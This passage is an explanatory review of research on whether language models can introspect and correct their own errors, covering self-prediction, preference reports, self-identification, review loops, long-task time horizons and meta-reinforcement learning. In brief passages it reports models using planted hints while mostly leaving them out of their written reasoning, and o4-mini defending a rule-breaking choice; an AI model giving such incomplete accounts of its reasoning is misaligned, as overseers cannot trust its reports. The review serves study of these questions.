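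After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

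The ability did not extend far. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They could predict whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but so could an observer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, apart from one that closely resembled the training questions.

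Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently working out its answer and reading off the second letter. This would explain why self-prediction fails for film reviews, since a single forward pass can produce "Fuji" but not a few hundred words. Self-prediction would also then be an example of privileged access without second-order representation, which Singh and colleagues warned about.

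### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may predict the other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. People often predict a sibling better than a stranger without access to either one's thoughts. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with nearly identical ones.

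They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

If a model assigns the first sentence four times the probability of the second, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow another model's.

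Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each model's answers followed its own probabilities better than those of unrelated models. But they followed the probabilities of very similar models about equally well, and once the researchers took similarity into account, being the same model made no further difference. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no privileged access.

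The models scored well on grammar by both methods, but the two methods often favoured different sentences. Agreement between them was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model talks about a sentence, it therefore seems to use partly different knowledge than when it writes.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly until they were trained to predict their own behaviour. Song and colleagues did no such training. Their objection still weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the two models are not nearly identical. It applies less to the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, since that experiment did not depend on a second model.

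### What an observer could find out at the same cost

A later paper by Song, Lederman and colleagues, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), sets a stricter standard. A process counts as introspection only if it gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had proposed that an accurate self-report counts as introspection if the internal state causes the report. Song and colleagues object that this definition is too generous, because it would include someone who wakes up, reads the thermometer a doctor has just used on them and announces that they have a fever.

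In Comşa and Shanahan's example, a model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own "temperature" was high or low. A higher temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, because the software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67 per cent chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and a 51 per cent chance at a temperature of 2.

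Song and colleagues repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always said their temperature was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, they judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing.

This negative result is not very surprising, because the software applies the temperature after the network's forward pass, so the hidden states contain no direct trace of it. A model that fails to report its temperature might still be able to report something its network does compute.

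The stricter standard matters more than the experiment because it also casts doubt on the positive results. An outsider who wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt and look. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter, and it is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be simpler, but Song and colleagues still cite the Binder study as evidence of privileged access. Whether that study meets the stricter standard depends on whether the observer may run the model, and there is little practical reason to forbid it. Introspection would be most useful where a model's report reveals something that nobody could easily learn from its behavior.

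### Self-prediction without training

*Me, Myself, and π* tested ten models for privileged access, using models that had no special training in self-prediction. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of one's own answer | 38% | 60% |
| Predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning | 54% | 70% |
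| Recognise which of several similar questions led to one's answer | 36% | 61% |
| Write clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word | 91% | 99% |

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real advantage. No model was best at every task. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, led on the first two but scored only 42 per cent on the third.

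The comparison is weaker evidence than Binder's, because the observers had not studied the models they were predicting. A model may have an advantage over them simply because it has the same vocabulary and habits as the model being predicted, as a closely related model would. In the clue game, for example, two copies of a model that associate the same things with "lighthouse" will understand each other's clues without having to examine their own thinking. The scores for recognising questions are also hard to interpret, since the paper describes five candidate questions in one place and three in another. One model scored 36 per cent, which is well above chance with five candidates (20 per cent) but close to chance with three (33 per cent).

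In the dilemma task, which also produced the evidence for attention diffusion, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was much closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer was. So the model can estimate the outcome of reasoning it has not yet done. Another model might make the same estimate by predicting what most careful reasoners would conclude.

### Describing habits and preferences

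Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe the habit, for example by saying that the code they write is insecure.

Singh and colleagues regard a related study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, who were choosing such things as flats, fridges or holidays. Each option had five numerical attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The value of an option to that person was

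value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

where the *x*s are the attributes and the *w*s are the weights. Someone with a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for distance from work would put up with a fairly long journey for a sunny flat. The training data contained 5,000 examples of choices but never stated the weights.

The models learned the weights well, and the weights implied by their choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In a separate conversation, where they could not see their earlier choices, the models were asked how much each attribute mattered. Their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Because the weights were random, common sense about what people want could not have produced this result. Models without the training gave answers that were almost unrelated to the weights.

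After a second round of training on accurate self-reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this round had not covered. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have, and those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

#### Remembering a fact about oneself

An accurate report of a preference can come from observing a decision or from remembering a fact. A person, for example, may say they are impatient because they notice themselves fidgeting in a queue, or because their family has told them so for years.

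Fine-tuning could give a language model the second kind of knowledge. The weights it adjusts both produce the model's choices and store its knowledge. Training on thousands of choices in favour of sunny flats might therefore store something like the fact "this person cares about light", which the model can retrieve without examining any decision. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also note that their test concerns lasting preferences, not the computation behind a single choice.

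An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* shows how easily training can produce such knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly chosen words. They then asked it to predict its first or second word, a question that had never appeared in training. The model became better at naming the right word because the association it had learned between the prompt and the word also helped it answer a question about itself.

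To distinguish observation from memory, researchers could alter how a model makes one decision and see whether its report changes too. A report based on a stored fact would stay the same. Existing evidence on single decisions is not encouraging. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. A model could therefore report a settled preference fairly well and still leave out what influenced its current answer.

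Chat formatting also affects what models say about themselves. Chat software puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, removed these markers from the input of eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. The models then produced fewer disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and more statements such as "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the hidden states that brought the disclaimers back when added, even without the markers. If a change of formatting can switch a model between these two ways of speaking, neither is reliable evidence about its internal states.

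### Can the input alone explain the answers?

Other researchers have tested models on facts taken directly from their hidden states. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live readout of a signal from their own body and learn to regulate it. Their version for language models has three steps:

1. The model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and the researchers record its hidden states.
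2. They multiply each hidden state *h* by a chosen direction *w* to get a single number, *w*·*h*, and label the sentence according to whether the number is high or low.
3. In a new conversation, the model sees a series of labelled sentences and has to predict the label of another one.

The labels come from the model's own states, but for some directions, correct predictions may not be evidence of introspection. In one version, *w* was the direction that best separated descriptions of wrongdoing from harmless ones. A model could learn from the examples that cruel acts get one label and kind acts the other, then predict most labels correctly without monitoring its states.

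Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before calculating the direction. The new direction still described something in the hidden states, but it no longer matched any difference in meaning between the sentences. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

In the other version, *w* was a direction along which the hidden states varied especially widely, and it did not necessarily correspond to wrongdoing. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, without access to the later hidden states from which the labels came.

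Ji-An's team also found that models could raise or lower the value of *w*·*h* when asked. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could do this by writing about a subject that shifts the value, which we already know models can do.

#### Conflicting beliefs

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could report which of two beliefs was stronger. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. They measured the strength of each belief, which they call belief dominance, across the network's layers and sorted the values into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict the group for a new case.

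Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only two words from each case, again as lists of numbers that no layer had processed. One classifier received the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome". The other received the true and false answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome". Neither saw the misleading evidence or any sign of a conflict.

| Model and belief | The model's accuracy | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
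|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers matched or beat the models in every comparison. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common the names are. A model is likely to stick to a fact about Paris, which appears very often in its training data, and to change its answer more easily about the capital of an obscure province.

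The classifiers' results show that the words alone contain enough information to explain the models' scores, so the scores are not evidence of privileged access. They don't show that a model could learn the same shortcut from the 30 examples it saw, because the classifiers' training sets were drawn from half of the 900 cases. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of either test might still find privileged access. The task with shuffled labels was especially demanding, since people can't report on an arbitrary pattern of activity in their brains either.

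In other studies, models trained to describe hidden states in words explained their own states better than those of other models. Singh and colleagues think this follows from how networks are built, because a model already works with its own kind of hidden states but needs extra training to interpret another model's.

### Which model am I?

The simplest facts about a model include its name and how capable it is. *who do llms self identify as*, a forum post, describes asking 190 models short questions about their identity without a system prompt (the instructions that normally come before a conversation). About 60 per cent of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once, although the median model did so in fewer than 1 per cent of its answers. For some time after ChatGPT appeared, almost any model trained as an assistant would name OpenAI as its maker, because ChatGPT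 was the typical example of an assistant in the available text.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) put similar questions to the latest Claude and OpenAI models. In its first quick results, the models could identify their family (such as Claude or ChatGPT) but not their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or version. The system prompt normally supplies these details.

They were also poor judges of their abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Recent models tended to underestimate themselves, whereas the models in Barkan's programming experiments were overconfident. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come largely from descriptions of earlier AI systems in their training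 text. They made millions of attempts at hard tasks during reinforcement learning, but they seem to have no memory of how well they did.

Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. Their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released later. Any observer who knew that date could have inferred the same thing.

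## Does reviewing its own work improve a language model's answers?

A model that has low confidence in an answer can withhold it or try to improve it. Developers often set up the second option as a loop in which separate prompts have the model write a draft, criticise it, and revise it in light of the criticism. Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction when the only feedback is the model's own text.

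Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 406, then reviews its work and corrects the answer to 408. The improvement could have come from any of four sources.

| Source | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside signal | The prompt told the model that 406 was wrong | Ask for a review without saying whether the draft is right |
| A second sample | The model started again and happened to get it right | Have it answer again without seeing the draft |
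| Extra computing time | The review gave it room to write out the steps | Give it the same room before its first answer |
| Detection of an error | It noticed that 7 × 4 is 28, so the answer must end in 8 | See whether it changes wrong answers and leaves right ones alone |

Only the last of these requires the model to examine its own work. The first two together can produce large gains. A model that gets 60 per cent of questions right will still get about 60 per cent right if it answers them all again. But if someone with the answer key has it retry only the questions it got wrong, and it gets 60 per cent of those right, its score rises to 84 per cent without the model having to find any errors itself.

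### Repairs and breakages

A review can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If it does this to 20 per cent of a model's right answers and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the effect on the model's score depends on what share of the answers the model got right at first.

| Out of 100 questions | Hard set | Medium set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 12 | 18 |
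| Changed from wrong to right | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Right after review | 45 | 60 | 75 |

On the medium set, 24 answers change between right and wrong while the score stays at 60. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general rule:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model whose first answers are mostly right has to review them very carefully, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If 95 per cent of its first answers are right and the review spoils 2 per cent of those, it has to correct 38 per cent of the wrong ones to keep accuracy at 95 per cent.

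A model's accuracy can stay about the same after review because its corrections and new errors nearly cancel out, or because it makes neither. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions went from 35 to 34.5 per cent when it was asked to review its answers. It changed 12.75 per cent of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems right before and after review.

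### From prompting to training

Two methods from 2023 popularized having a model review its own work. In Self-Refine, Aman Madaan and colleagues had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it. This improved results on tasks such as writing dialogue but barely helped on mathematics, where ChatGPT's comment was usually that everything looked good. In Reflexion, Noah Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a note on why an attempt had failed and read the note before trying again. The information that an attempt had failed came from the agent's environment, for example when a program it had written failed a test.

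Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model stopped as soon as it was right, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without the key, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89 per cent after two.

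Much of the difficulty is in finding the error. Zhang cites work by Gladys Tyen and colleagues showing that a model that can correct a mistake someone has pointed out may not be able to find it on its own. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes methods such as Reflexion as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well.

In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to correct themselves, using a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The model answered each question twice and received extra reward when its second answer improved on the first. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on competition mathematics, as percentages of all problems.

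| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Second answer right | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Nearly all of this difference came from the model changing fewer of its right answers. The share of its wrong answers that it corrected also rose, from about 10 to about 15 per cent, though it should have fallen if the model had simply learned to change less. So the training seems to have made the model somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, at least in mathematics.

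Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, review their work without a separate prompt. Their written reasoning often contains phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". Knowing where these phrases come from would not show whether they improve the answer.

### Does the reasoning after "wait" change anything?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each model. Another language model marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

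More than 90 per cent of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though one would expect the opposite if doubt about the answer prompted the checking.

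The rate of confirmation is high partly because a correct first answer needs no correction. Kang and colleagues also did not count errors that the models caught before reaching a first answer, so their figures show only that a final check achieves little.

The researchers then tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They cut correct solutions off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version. Every version contained the same amount of text. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on longer reflections mostly taught the models to solve problems on the first try and hardly improved their ability to correct a wrong answer.

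d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach at any point in the reasoning, including before the first answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million reasoning traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed their approach in only about 6 per cent of traces, and did not do so more often as training went on. Traces with such a change were usually less accurate than those without one.

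This does not prove that changing approach does harm, since a model is more likely to switch when it is already struggling. In a more informative experiment, the researchers measured how uncertain a model had been, using the entropy of its token probabilities, and had it try again with an added instruction to reconsider. When the models had been highly uncertain, this raised accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems by 8.4 percentage points. The models' own changes of approach did not reliably help, even when they were uncertain. The models could therefore have used their uncertainty to decide when to reconsider, but the researchers had to do this for them. Some of the gain may also have come from simply trying again.

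Reviewing an answer can even entrench a mistake. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models state false claims with high confidence and then reinforce them through flawed reflection. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models tend to be less accurate when they make longer corrections, though harder questions may also call for longer corrections.

### Repeating the same mistake

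Most of these studies used problems with one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers and a few strict rules. They asked models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question their first thought. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

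A valid question had to be clear, have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, need only simple mathematics, and not copy the existing test. In one version of the task, the models invented their questions. In the other, they had to find suitable trick questions already in circulation but not in the test. The eight models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek Reasoner.

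Each session had three stages:

1. The model wrote four questions, and three language models checked them: GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the eight being tested. A question failed if any of the three found that it broke a rule.
2. The model learned which questions had failed, explained why and wrote advice for its next attempt.
3. The model replaced the failed questions. It did this separately with three kinds of advice (keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions) and once with no advice at all.

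On average, only 0.9 of the four questions in a session were valid at first, and 1.8 were valid after the models replaced the failures. This is a modest gain, considering that the models didn't have to work out which questions had failed. When a replacement also failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85 per cent of the time. That is only somewhat more than the 75 per cent or so expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common.

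Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from trying again. One can check this by comparing the success rates of first attempts and replacements. The last column is calculated from the average scores before and after reflection.

| Version | First attempts that were valid | Replacements that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 13% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 44% |
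| Both | 23% | 27% |

The figures support the paper's conclusion for the first version, where the replacements did no better than the original questions. In the second version, the replacements did clearly better, so the feedback or the advice may have helped. The advice added little. Replacing questions without advice worked about as well as replacing them with keywords or instructions. Explanations did better on average, but the difference was not reliable in six of the eight models.

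In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known questions. When told that its choice had failed, it justified the riddle and used it again. The model could repeat the rule against copying, but it did not check its choice against the existing questions.

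The researchers also found no advantage for reasoning models. They write that these models gained less than the others, but their results for each model show the same average gain in both groups, about 0.9 questions per session. The success rates are uncertain because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with human judges. The models came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and Stav's newer studies used different tasks.

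### Does reflection need an anchor outside the text?

Bentley DeVilling argues that these failures are unavoidable when a model has only its own text to work with. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, describes each round of review as

*S*ₙ = *f*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *E*)

where *S*ₙ is the state of the reasoning after round *n* and *E* is evidence from outside, such as a search result or the output of a program. Without any *E*, the model keeps applying the same function to its own output. DeVilling predicts that it will settle into rewording what it already has. A person who rereads an essay can improve the prose this way, but can't find out whether its dates are right without looking them up.

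DeVilling had three small models from 2024 revise their answers ten times. The share of the text that changed in each round fell from 19 per cent in the first rounds to 9 per cent in later ones. Accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly. In another condition, the models received one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round. The amount of change then rose by 28 per cent.

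Change in a model's answers is weak evidence, because a model that has reached the right answer should also stop changing it. Adding new material to a prompt tends to change the output, whether or not the material helps. The accuracy results are better evidence, but they come from small models that are now two years old.

The argument goes too far, because a reasoner without new evidence can still discover what follows from things it already knows. Someone who gets 406 for 17 × 24 can catch the mistake by working out 17 × 25, which is 425, and subtracting 17 to get 408. DeVilling accepts that a theorem prover makes progress because it checks each step against axioms. A language model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can also check its steps against those rules, though less reliably.

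Stav and colleagues tested this kind of checking on newer models. They gave five models logic puzzles in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a whole formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are both true. A solution can be very hard to find when the formula is long, but it is easy to check, one bracket at a time. The table shows results, as percentages of all answers, for these puzzles and for the hard multiple-choice questions on which Haiku's score hardly changed.

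| Model | Logic puzzles: corrected | Logic puzzles: spoiled | Multiple choice: corrected | Multiple choice: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Without outside feedback, the models corrected many of their wrong answers to the logic puzzles and changed hardly any right answers to wrong ones, as we would expect if they could detect their own errors. Extra computing time probably explains some of the corrections, since Stav and colleagues did not give the models as much time for their first answers. But if the models had just started over, they would probably have changed more of their right answers to wrong ones.

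Zhang's results for school mathematics also contradict the strict version of the Mirror Loop. Without feedback, one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model corrected 130 wrong answers and changed 44 correct ones to wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 17.4 to 43 per cent, but this is poor evidence of self-correction. That model normally gets more than 80 per cent of these problems right when it writes out its steps, so its first answers probably left it too little room to reason. Review lowered the accuracy of ten of the 28 models that Zhang tested on these problems.

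Review can therefore help without information from outside the text, but the model must be able to check its answer more reliably than it produced it. Stav and colleagues had two stronger models rate how easy answers were to check in different kinds of reasoning task. Review tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). A successful check need not involve privileged access, because another model could have checked the same text in the same way.

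When a task offers no such check, the wording of the request can have a large effect. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models that had answered yes-or-no questions about a text. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch answers made the models change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Stav and colleagues found a similar tendency in Claude Haiku when it played the word game Codenames. It replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and did worse as a result.

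A model might do better if it reviewed only the answers it was unsure of. Zhang trained a separate program to decide, from signals such as the model's confidence, whether a first answer needed revision. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 per cent when it revised every answer and 86 per cent when the program chose which answers to revise. But for a Qwen3 coding model working on cause-and-effect questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, while using the program brought no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. At best, they show again that a model's first answer contains signs that it may be wrong, which another system can use.

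### The argument from long tasks

Models can complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which is hard to explain if they are so poor at finding their own mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Since May 2026, when METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

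A simple calculation shows why this seems to require self-correction. Suppose that a 16-hour task consists of 160 steps of six minutes each, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. To succeed half the time, an agent can leave an error in only about one step in 230, because

(1 − 1/230)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.5

If it makes a mistake in one step in 20, it has to find and correct about 91 per cent of its mistakes.

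The real requirement may be much lower. METR explains that agents usually take fewer actions than people and can often write code in one go. If an agent finishes the same task in 30 larger steps, it can leave an error in one of every 44 steps. Many errors are also harmless or easy to fix later. But METR describes a typical task of several hours as repeated debugging, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that succeeds at such a task must be correcting some of its earlier work.

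METR's time horizon doesn't show how much of the error detection the agent does itself. Suppose an agent runs a program and gets an error message for a division by zero on line 12. The software has found the error and its location, and the agent only has to fix it. Now suppose the agent suspects its program will fail on an empty list and writes a test to check. METR's result counts both cases equally, even though in the second the agent had to recognise a possible weakness in its own work before the test could show whether it was real.

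A proof checker, which tests every step of a mathematical proof, can make up for almost any lack of self-criticism in a model. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 300 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one valid proof, and the checker will find it even if the model rates all 300 as equally likely to be right. The model must still be able to produce a valid proof occasionally, and on hard problems it may also have to learn from the rejected attempts.

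If models depend on such signals, they should do worse where none are available, and METR's results partly support this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, though, and METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR also found that agents do substantially worse on software tasks when their work is graded as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

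These tasks lack a checker, and models have also had much less training on them than on programming, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where software cannot score the result. Current agents can also fail at work that software can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. A failed test shows that something is wrong with a program, but it may not show whether the agent should fix one line or rethink the whole design.

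A direct test would be to plant mistakes in agents' earlier work on the same long task and count how many they correct with and without compilers, tests and error messages. Agents that correct these mistakes might still misjudge the work as a whole, since several agents in Barkan and colleagues' programming experiments grew more confident even on tasks they would fail.

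## Does meta-reinforcement learning teach an agent to reflect?

SCoRe trained a model by rewarding it for improving on its first answer to a question. Meta-reinforcement learning applies the same idea, which predates SCoRe, to whole tasks. It trains an agent on many related tasks, gives it time to experiment with each, and rewards it for its total result. The agent does best if it uses its early experience of a task to change what it does later. If reflection means examining one's conduct and adjusting it, this training might seem to reward reflection directly.

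### Two loops

Two groups published versions of the method in November 2016: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Both used a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each step to the next. It therefore has the loop that a transformer lacks within a single forward pass. Training goes like this:

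1. Software draws a task at random and clears the network's hidden state.
2. The network acts many times. After each action, it receives its last action and the resulting reward as input.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high total rewards more likely, and the process starts again with a new task.

The outer loop is the whole cycle, which slowly changes the weights over thousands of tasks. The inner loop is the second step, where only the hidden state changes. To show that the inner loop was a form of learning, Wang and colleagues fixed the weights after training and gave the network new tasks, and it still improved within each one. When the network did not receive the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

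The outer loop maximises the expected return over a distribution of tasks:

*J*(θ) = average over tasks *m* from *D* of E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ | *m*, θ]

Here θ stands for the weights, *D* for the distribution of tasks, and *r*₁ to *r*ₜ for the rewards from the first step on a task to the last. In Duan and colleagues' version, later rewards count for slightly less, and the sum covers several attempts at the same task. An agent rewarded for each attempt separately would have no reason to use one to gather information for the next. The formula has no term for uncertainty or learning, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the need to explore is only implicit in this objective.

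### A slot machine with two arms

The standard example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose two arms pay out with different, unknown probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' simplest version, each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent has 100 pulls. Suppose that it has pulled the left arm four times, won three times, and not yet tried the right arm. With these uniform priors, the chance of winning on an arm's next pull is

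(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses so far | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Relative belief in a payout probability *p* | *p*³(1 − *p*) | the same for every *p* |
| Chance of winning on the next pull | 4/6, or 0.67 | 1/2, or 0.50 |
| Chance of being the better arm | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If only one pull remained, the agent should choose the left arm. But it has 96 pulls left, and the right arm has a one in three chance of being better. One simple plan is to try the right arm, go back to the left for good if either of the first two pulls loses, and stay on the right if both win.

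The first pull costs 1/6 of a win on average, the difference between 4/6 and 1/2. If it wins, the right arm's expected payout rises to 2/3, the same as the left arm's, so the second pull costs nothing. Both pulls win with a probability of 1/3, which raises the right arm's expected payout to 3/4. Each of the remaining 94 pulls is then worth 1/12 more than a pull on the left. The expected gain is

(1/3 × 94 × 1/12) − 1/6 ≈ 2.4 wins

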